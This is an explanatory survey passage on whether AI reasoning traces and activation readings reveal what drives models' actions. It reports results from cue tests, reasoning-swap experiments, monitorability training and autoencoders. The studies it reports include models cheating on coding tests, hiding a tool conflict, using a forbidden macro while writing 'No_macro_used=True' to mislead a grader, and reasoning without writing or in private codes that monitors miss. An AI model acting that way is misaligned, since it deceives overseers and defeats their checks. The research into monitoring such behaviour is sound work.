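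Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem of traces omitting what moved the decision in two environments, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions that included a patient's opinion. OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave "an independent-looking rationale". This kind of omission is the hardest for a user to notice because the stated reason looks sufficient without the missing factor.

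Yet in the patient-opinion environment, Astra's *final answers* cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness. Young's keyword search instead compared final answers with reasoning, and the answers revealed much less. A builder who has access to both texts should check both, because a cue missing from the chain of thought may appear in the answer.

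Traces also lost information through their wording. In coding tasks that the model couldn't solve without breaking a rule, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary modularization (splitting a program into parts). OpenAI doesn't treat this as evidence of deliberate concealment. But to someone approving the change, "bypass the restriction" and "make the code modular" suggest very different decisions.

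Some of the scores reflect problems with the tests. One environment checks whether a model gets consent before an action that requires confirmation. When OpenAI reviewed Astra's long chains of thought in this environment, most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. In some cases the model had relied on an approval that the monitor couldn't see, and in others the monitor and grader differed on which file operation needed approval. Small changes in such a score are weak evidence of how well the agent explained itself.

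The system card also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than that of its predecessors, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Some of those phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. Missing summaries were a bigger obstacle for an outside reader, with up to 80% absent in long simulated cyberattacks.

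### Solving problems without writing

The necessity argument applies only to tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, so researchers have begun to measure how difficult a task must be before a model needs it. They ask a model to answer problems immediately, without a chain of thought, and estimate how long each problem would take a person. The model's *time horizon* is the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time.

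Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a no-CoT time horizon of about three minutes, and the time horizons of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. OpenAI reports that AISI measured time horizons on competition mathematics of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. That increase of about 8.6 times is a little over three doublings, which would have taken about three years at the pace Redwood found.

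*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. AISI cautioned that its estimate for Astra may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems during training.

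These results weaken the assumption that Astra must use its chain of thought to solve a problem. They don't show that its written reasoning has no effect, since a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use its chain of thought when it has one. A model whose limit without writing approaches half an hour could handle many decisions larger than the choice of a courier without writing down the crucial step, although success on competition mathematics may not carry over to planning a delivery.

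Part of this trend may be a side effect of making models better. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined how stages of development at OpenAI affect two warning signs. One is how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The other is *controllability*, or how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should contain or look like.

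Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text written by other models could each make the chain of thought more controllable. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they call both the ability to reason without writing and controllability imperfect proxies.

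OpenAI's 2025 study was more reassuring about reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose early in large training runs and didn't decline much afterward. This is consistent with the later study, because a model can gain more control over its text without writing less informative text by default. But the 2025 result covered only two runs, and Astra's lower scores came after it.

### Training for more informative reasoning

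Training might make reasoning more informative as well as less. In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought helps predict its output (*Monitorability Is Trainable*). The method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behavior, so the model isn't directly rewarded for satisfying a particular monitor.

With P, C and A again standing for the prompt, chain of thought and answer (which can include an action), training tries to increase I(A; C | P). This is the information that the chain of thought provides about the answer beyond what the prompt already provides. The model responds to each prompt n times, and each response earns the reward

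r = (1/|a|) × [ln π(a | p, c) − ln((1/n) Σₖ π(a | p, cₖ))].

Here π is the probability the model gives to answer a, and |a| is the answer's length in tokens. The first term uses the chain of thought that came with the answer. The second averages the probability over all n chains of thought for that prompt.

Suppose the courier agent handles one request four times, and two chains of thought favor FedEx while two favor UPS. The probability of booking FedEx is 0.9 after each chain that favors FedEx and 0.1 after each that favors UPS, so the average is 0.5. If the booking is one token long and a chain favoring FedEx leads to a FedEx booking, the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four chains instead contain the same vague sentence about speed and the probability is 0.5 after each, the reward is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

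Anwar and colleagues add two restrictions. They concentrate the reward on the less informative chains of thought, so that training can't succeed just by improving the ones that are already good. They also penalize the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by using a private code, such as "good morning" to mean FedEx.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a forerunner of this work, explains why the benefits might extend to properties that nobody chose in advance. Let Y be any property of the answer, such as whether the booking exceeds $120. Then

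I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | P, Y).

If the chain of thought gains information about the answer during training and loses none, the first term on the right can't fall for any property Y, and it must rise for some properties. But training may also remove information, and then the total could rise even as the chain becomes less informative about the price.

According to the earlier work, the method could also, if taken to an extreme, lead the chain of thought simply to repeat the output. For example, "I'll book FedEx" predicts the booking perfectly without explaining it. If the courier list is in the prompt and the agent always books the first courier on it, the prompt alone determines the booking. I(A; C | P) is then zero whatever the agent writes, so the reward can't favor an honest account of list order over a false one about urgency. Training on other decisions might still indirectly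 encourage the agent to write the real reason.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains of thought. A language model rated each chain from 0 to 4 for *coverage*, whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output, and for *legibility*, whether a person could understand it. The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two. On GPQA Diamond, shortening reduced the average from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training then recovered part of the loss while keeping most of the savings in length:

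| Test questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The method recovered more than half the average loss on only one of the three sets, and the least on the mathematics problems. The amounts are also small in absolute terms, for example about 0.18 points on the four-point scale for GPQA Diamond. A language model supplied the ratings, so they don't show that a person about to approve an action would find the text clearer.

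Another experiment started with a small coding model whose chain of thought rarely revealed when it was cheating on tests. Training raised the share of cheating that a monitor detected from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A version trained to write equally long chains of thought reached 3.9% detection, so length explains little of the gain. Without the penalty on changed meanings, detection rose to 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. The unpenalized version scores higher on g-mean², at about 0.44 against 0.36, but users might still prefer the penalized version because the other falsely flags about one in five honest programs.

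Anwar and colleagues also applied the training to models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately made worse. After the training, monitors that read the chain of thought and classifiers that read the models' activations both predicted unsafe behavior better on three benchmarks. The reasoning also had more influence on the final answer.

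## Experiments that edit the reasoning and watch the action

Counting mentions shows whether an influence on the decision appears in the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning had any effect on the action. To test this, researchers change the written reasoning, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. They can cut the reasoning off partway, replace it with other text, or swap in reasoning that the model wrote for a different situation.

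For the courier agent, a researcher would keep the request, the quotes and the order of the list the same, and replace the reasoning with a version that ends with a decision to book UPS. If the agent then books UPS, the text controls the booking. If it still books FedEx, something else controls the booking, and a user who reads the text before approving the payment learns little about why the agent chose FedEx.

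### A swap, step by step

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran this test on agents that archive files. The agent has to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching a locked one. It sees at the start which files are locked. It occasionally gets a message that a background job has switched a file's lock, but the message doesn't include whether the file is now locked or unlocked. The agent has to work that out from the history, which stays in its prompt.

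The swap had four steps:

1. The researchers took a saved point in a run and made two copies of the history. The copies differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, and nothing later in the history mentioned that lock.
2. The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote its own reasoning for each copy.
3. It chose a command based on that reasoning. Across 114 pairs, it moved the file 45 times when the file was unlocked and never when it was locked.
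4. The researchers put the reasoning for the unlocked copy into the locked copy and had the model choose again.

After the swap, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 pairs, although the history in its prompt still showed that the file was locked. Even when the model was free to move the file, it often chose another command and moved the file in only 45 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history made a difference in at most two pairs. The newer Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly and moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs.

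The researchers also tried a smaller edit, changing only the statements about the lock. The decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The command apparently followed the plan in the text, even when the facts above it no longer supported that plan. If a user corrects the courier agent's reasoning to say that UPS collects until 6 p.m. but leaves the plan to book FedEx unchanged, the agent may still book FedEx. The user should therefore have it reason again with the corrected fact.

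Mouseli and Moayedi also checked whether any extra text would help. Without reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 6% with its own reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an equally long row of dots left the rate at 47%. An accurate table of every lock, placed right before the command, reduced it only to 32%, so the model's own reasoning must have contributed more than the facts.

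The second set of pairs was harder because the lock switched once after the start and the model had to keep track of it. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 4 with its own. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved it with either, doing so in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 7 with its own, so the swap made little difference.

Old reasoning can also mislead an agent. In some runs, the agent had noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning again, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the prompt, but in only 10 without them. When it reasoned again with the notes in the prompt, it moved the file in 21 cases. If a user takes an hour to approve a plan, the agent should check whether anything has changed and reason again before it acts.

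### Early decisions that text can still change

In the forced-answer tests by Datta and colleagues, described earlier, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries across all tasks, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Even on harder questions, drawn from graduate-level science, competition mathematics and a set of expert-level academic questions, 32 to 67% of the reasoning came after the answer had settled. A module that summarizes the end of a trace may therefore summarize text the model wrote after it had in effect decided.

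Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, acting as an agent that moves through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text also contained an explicit commitment to a move. In all but one of these, the forced choice had settled before that commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier.

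The decision was still open to influence, although this makes the second half of the reasoning look like commentary. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the unfinished reasoning asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The forced choice switched every time if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

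Truncating the reasoning shows what the model would choose if it had to stop there, and adding a sentence shows whether new text could still change that choice. An agent choosing a courier may settle on FedEx in its first sentence and still switch to UPS if a sentence added later favors UPS. So an early decision does not mean that a user's correction will come too late, though a user's reply is not the same as a sentence inserted into the model's own reasoning.

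Okcu and colleagues also gave the model the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. On average, the model assigned a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that fitted the substituted reasoning, and 13 to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for that grid.

### From reasoning to conclusion to action

An agent's action can fail to match its reasoning either because its conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning or because it doesn't carry out that conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these two causes in poker, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

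Most of the apparent mismatch between the agents' stated decisions and their actions came from faulty text parsing. A program searched their free-form reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and compared the last one with the action. It reported a mismatch in 26% of Haiku's decisions and 22% of Gemini's. But the agents consider several actions before choosing one, and the program often picked out the wrong phrase. When the agents had to write their decision on a separate, labeled line, the mismatch rate fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Gemini. DeepSeek's was 1.4%.

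A builder can avoid this mistake by having the agent put its planned booking in a separate field, as in TriEx's poker records. The module then doesn't have to infer the agent's choice from a paragraph that mentions three couriers.

The other step, from reasoning to conclusion, was less reliable. Wang had Haiku write down its *equity*, the share of the pot it could expect to win, and the *pot odds*, the equity it would need for a call to break even. Haiku also had to restate the prompt's rule, which was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku called instead, and wrote that the hand had only "marginal strength".

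Wang compared Haiku's decisions with a reference calculation and sorted the 653 wrong ones that had all four lines:

| Cause of the wrong decision | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor estimate of equity | 38% |
| Decision contradicts the stated numbers and rule | 33% |
| Close call | 29% |

In 217 of the 218 contradictions, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. If the model simply couldn't compare two numbers, it should have made errors in both directions. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Contradictions were much rarer for DeepSeek, making up 8% of its errors.

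Wang says the gap lies between reasoning and conclusion, and the evidence supports that for Haiku. However, the rule came from the prompt, so Haiku may have been playing by a more cautious judgment all along and copying out the rule because it had to. The experiment also didn't edit any reasoning, so it shows a contradiction but not what caused the decision.

Even so, contradictions like these are easy to catch before the agent acts. Suppose the courier agent writes that it will take the cheapest courier that arrives by 9:00, lists UPS at $100 with an 8:30 arrival, and then proposes FedEx at $150. A short program could check the proposal against the written reasoning and hold the booking, without examining the model's internal computation.

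### Knowing the facts and acting against them

Okcu and colleagues' *belief-action gap* concerns an agent that has the right information and doesn't use it. It is the expected value of the best action, given the agent's beliefs, minus the expected value of the action it takes:

R = maxₐ′ E[value of a′] − E[value of a].

Suppose the courier agent believes there is an 80% chance that UPS can still collect today. A UPS booking is worth 10 if UPS can collect and 0 if it can't, and FedEx is worth 6 either way. The expected value is 8 for UPS and 6 for FedEx, so the gap is 2 if the agent books FedEx. The gap is zero if it books UPS, even if UPS then fails to collect. That failure would come from missing information, which the researchers measure separately.

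In the grid, the researchers estimated the agent's beliefs from its activations and inferred its values from its moves. The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, while the activations gave a less precise picture of the agent's position. This suggests that reasoning helped the agent use what it knew rather than know its position better.

The evidence for this is weak. In held-out data, the inferred values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45%. The researchers also fitted separate values for the two stages, so 0.47 and 0.27 may not be on quite the same scale.

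The researchers also found support for this conclusion without relying on inferred values, by asking the model about the current state of the grid throughout its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three examples, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still walked into the wall. So if a user asks the courier agent whether FedEx will meet the deadline, it may correctly say no and then book FedEx anyway.

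### Does the stated maneuver fix the path?

A driving model's action is a path, so an edit to its reasoning can shift the action slightly or a lot. Such edits are the test of mechanistic faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues defined. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four models by rewriting the stated decision, swapping in a decision from another scene, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless characters.

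Because any change in wording can nudge the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

Δ = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after a paraphrase, original path).

D is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 meters and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 meters. To compare models, the researchers expressed this effect as a share of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives these shares for two of the edits. The last column covers unedited runs in which the model wrote that it would go left or right.

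| Model | Deleting the reasoning | Rewriting the decision | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | About 0% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | About 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's reasoning text usually predicted the direction of its path, but editing the text was a poor way to control the path. Rewriting the stated decision changed the path much less than deleting the text did. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the reverse. In unedited runs, its stated direction was right less than half the time. Deleting its reasoning changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, so the model hardly needed the text, yet a false decision could still divert the path.

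The measurements may make the models look worse than they are, for two reasons. Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, so 19% of its effect is not necessarily small. Checking whether a path ends to the left or right is also a crude way to detect a slight nudge on a curved road. Still, a passenger who read "left" from either Alpamayo model would have learned almost nothing about which way the car was about to go.

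Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that the models had cited as reasons from the camera images. The new reasoning never cited the missing object as present, which shows that the text depended on the scene. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's written plan was to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the written plan was to nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

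In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) also tested models' explanations separately from their driving. They asked driving models how the car's behavior would change if, for example, a green light were red, and compared the models' predicted paths with reference paths for the changed scene. Models that answered the questions better did not predict better paths. With only about ten models, this comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship, but the individual paths were also poor. Most either changed too much or did not change at all.

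### Training for consistency and for control

Training for better driving doesn't reliably improve the reasoning. When Foutter and colleagues compared 200 scenes, they found that further training sometimes improved the path even when the text no longer fitted the scene. They therefore trained a model with an additional reward for consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the path. On about 20,000 unseen German driving scenarios, 61% of its traces passed all five consistency checks, compared with 43% for a model trained only to predict accurate paths. The average path error rose by about 4%.

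They measured this improvement with Gemini, which had also labeled the data for the reward, so the model may have partly learned what Gemini accepts. They also tested the model on 66 scenes with artificial hazards, such as a falling cyclist. Its reasoning and path both responded properly in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three for the other models, but that difference is too small to mean much.

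Foutter and colleagues' training made the explanations more consistent, but they never replaced the stated maneuver to see whether the path changed with it, so it is unknown whether the training gave the stated maneuver more control over the car. AutoVLA's results show that text and path can agree even when changing the text barely changes the path.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tested a method that directly trains a model's reasoning to control its output. The most successful version, CoT Gradient, keeps the reward used in standard reinforcement learning but lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to weight updates.

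The first test was arithmetic with a "professor's guess" in the prompt, which was correct 75% of the time. Under standard training, a small Gemma model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. The researchers then changed the guess either in the prompt or where it appeared in the chain of thought, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers. They combined the two shifts into one score:

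(shift from the text − shift from the prompt) / (shift from the text + shift from the prompt).

If changing the text causes a shift of 0.3 and changing the prompt causes a shift of 0.1, the score is 0.5, and the text has more influence. Under standard training, the score became increasingly negative, so the prompt had more influence. With CoT Gradient, the score stayed near or above zero.

In a second experiment, the model had to repair faulty programs and could cheat by writing a lookup table of the answers the visible tests expected. CoT Gradient did not stop the cheating, but the plan to cheat appeared in the chain of thought far more often than under standard training, where the text usually described an honest repair. The user could therefore read about the lookup table before running the code.

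The benefit also carried over to a different task. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and then added wrong hints. The model followed them about as often as one with standard training, but when it did, the hint appeared in its reasoning around 90% of the time. With standard training, such mentions became rarer over time.

### Which sentences matter

An explanation module can't show the user the whole trace, so it has to pick the parts that matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify those parts by reading the text. The reasoning was mostly about mathematics.

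The researchers measured a step's importance without editing it. They had the model finish its response 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points with high confidence. In one geometry problem, the model suspected a mistake in two almost identical steps. The first didn't change the probability, while the second led the model to a sign error in a coordinate and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

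Such steps were rare, making up about 2% of the total for Qwen3-1.7B without its long reasoning mode, although harder problems almost always had at least one. Language models that judged each step's importance from the text did better than chance, but fell far short of the best accuracy possible given the noise in the measurements.

Training the judges for the task helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that each stronger judge ranked highest, 55 to 60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, compared with only 8 to 16% in responses with correct answers. Wrong answers may be easier for the judges because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to guess.

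People did little better than chance at a related task in the study by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg described earlier. A module that picks "the key reason" by reading the trace may therefore pick a sentence that made no difference to the action. Rerunning the model would be a better guide, but a trace of 100 steps would take about 5,000 reruns, which is too slow to do before most bookings.

However, a step can be necessary and still score zero. Suppose that every time the courier agent starts again, it works out that UPS would arrive too late. Writing this conclusion down doesn't change the probability of a FedEx booking, because the agent would have reached it anyway. Yet the booking may depend entirely on that conclusion. Du and colleagues give a similar example with a logical expression.

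### How both kinds of test can be right

The file-lock swaps make written reasoning look powerful, while the cue tests found that it often omits what moved the decision. These results conflict only if a text that controls an action must also contain the real reasons for it. The courier agent shows the four possibilities when list order favors FedEx:

| | Booking follows the text | Booking ignores the text |
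|---|---|---|
| **Text mentions list order** | Honest reasoning that leads to the booking | A correct account that has no effect |
| **Text omits list order** | List order puts "FedEx" into the text, and the text leads to the booking | A false account of a choice made elsewhere |

A swap test distinguishes the columns, and a cue test the rows. The agent described earlier, which names the first courier on the list while citing urgency, belongs in the lower left because it passes a swap test but fails a cue test.

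The tasks also differ. In the file experiment, the model had to combine events from a long history, and it made many more mistakes without reasoning. In many cue tests, the cue leaves the model little to work out. Du and colleagues saw this when they added a cue to questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that contained a consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, because with the cue almost every continuation led to the same answer from the start.

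Even this doesn't prove that the cue bypassed the reasoning, because the model wrote new reasoning with the cue still in the prompt each time it restarted. Only editing the reasoning directly could show whether the cue bypassed it.

The driving results agree better with the pessimistic reading of the cue tests. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to the presence of text than to its meaning, and the text from both Alpamayo models often gave the wrong direction. One likely reason is that the images already contain most of what the model needs to choose a path, just as a cue already contains the answer to a question.

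*Faithfulness as Information Flow* directly compares the two kinds of evidence. When a hint changed a model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning far more often than a distilled DeepSeek model did. But when the researchers blocked each model's access to its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers changed less than the DeepSeek model's. A second measure, based on gradients, instead indicated that Qwen3-8B depended more on its reasoning. The paper treats the blocking measure as biased. That may be right, but a model can also disclose what influenced it without needing the written reasoning to reach its answer, so disagreement between the measures doesn't prove that one is faulty.

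### Small models and borrowed text

Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, because researchers need to insert text into the raw reasoning and rerun the model many times. The file experiment used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues relied mainly on one with 1.7 billion. The swaps might be less effective on a stronger model, which might detect that the planted reasoning contradicts its prompt and ignore it. A stronger model might also depend less on the text, as GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve long problems without writing suggests.

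Tasks involving files, grids and poker hands are useful because researchers know the correct action. But they leave out much of what makes real delegation difficult, such as vague instructions and conflicting interests. In the file experiment, for example, the rule about locks was unambiguous.

Edited reasoning is also unnatural. During normal use, a model's chain of thought rarely makes firm statements about a situation that differs from the one in its prompt, and the model may follow such text because it hasn't learned to question it. Mouseli and Moayedi reduced this problem by using the model's own reasoning from an almost identical history. The sentence that Okcu and colleagues inserted is more artificial because it only asserted which move was correct.

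Builders can run these tests on models they host themselves. The developers of Claude and GPT models withhold the raw reasoning, so outsiders can't edit it and depend on those developers to run the tests and publish the results.

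## Reading a model's activations instead of its text

When an agent's reasoning is missing, withheld or misleading, an explanation module can work from its activations instead. GPT-6 Astra sometimes writes almost no reasoning, and a courier agent that follows list order may write only about urgency, but the activations that produce the decision exist in both cases. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a classifier on activations to predict only whether a model would call a tool. Newer methods train a language model to turn activations into sentences. Unlike the *Frogger* translators, they start from the agent's own computation.

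### Asking a second model

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by giving a copy of the model under study extra training. To question the courier agent this way, a builder would:

1. Pause the agent just before it books and save its activations at the last few tokens, from a layer about halfway through the network.
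2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question such as "Why is the agent choosing FedEx?"
3. Run the oracle and, after its second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle answer in words.

The formula for the third step is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the saved one and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers all arrive at a suitable size.

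The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, they answered questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone the instructions required. In others, they answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, they predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the saved activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. When models gave hints about a secret word without stating it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. These results are impressive because the oracles never saw activations from such models in training, but the error rates are far too high for checking a single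 booking. The oracles also answer when they have little evidence, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty.

A question can cause errors by suggesting its own answer. For example, an oracle might output "yes" when asked whether the agent chose FedEx because it was first in the list, even if the list order had no effect.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An oracle learns from questions with known answers, but nobody has an answer key for everything in an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and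 writes a description z, usually four or five short snippets. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a vector, AR(z). Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²].

The verbalizer receives a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller reconstruction error, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's descriptions.

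The usual score for an NLA is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for a made-up example:

| The agent is reading | Activation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx's quote | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
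| UPS's quote | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The average activation is (0.5, 0.5). The average error is 0.15 and the average distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

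The formula doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training, during which a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial style. The descriptions are readable, but part of their vocabulary comes from another model's guesses about what language models think.

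### What descriptions have revealed

In one example, descriptions of a model's activations showed a plan before the model carried it out. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before it wrote the second line, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. To test whether this plan affected the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something that affects the next line.

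A case involving a tool is closer to an agent's work. Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so a module that stopped one token earlier would have missed them.

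In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test. An automated auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. Even a low success rate is useful to an auditor, who can try again and follow up suspicions, but a user deciding whether to approve a single payment would miss the problem most of the time.

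### Confabulated details

Activation readings often contain *confabulations*, which are fluent but false statements. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Another description named a source that wasn't mentioned in the passage it described, which was about Korean historical records.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a text were more often true than statements about specific details. Statements that recurred at several neighboring tokens were also more reliable. The share of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose.

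For the courier agent, a builder could trust "an urgent delivery" more than "$150 by 8:30". A program could compare prices and times with the prompt and delete the false ones. It couldn't check "the agent prefers the first courier" this way, because the prompt doesn't contain the agent's reason. The researchers based their rules of thumb only on statements about the input text, so nobody knows whether they hold for statements about reasons.

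### A score that compares vectors

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "FedEx" and "UPS" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds the activation. The rebuilt vectors and the FVE stay exactly the same, but the user reads the wrong courier. If AV is the verbalizer, σ is any reversible change of wording and ∘ means applying the step on the right first, then

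(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV.

The proof shows only that such a code is possible. Real NLAs may not use one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, the FVE dropped only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. Denamganaï also tested a reconstructor from a different model family on descriptions from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It separated true from false accounts about as well as the NLA's own reconstructor did. For an NLA built on Gemma-3-12B, the outside reconstructor did worse on one version of the test, so that NLA's descriptions may use some conventions that its own reconstructor can decode but others miss.

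*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that plain English doesn't solve the problem, and distinguishes identifying a state from explaining what it does. A description for the courier agent might read, "The agent is comparing quotes, and it favors whichever courier comes first." The words about comparing quotes may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region. If so, changing the rest to "it favors the most reliable courier" would barely lower the score, even though only one version is true.

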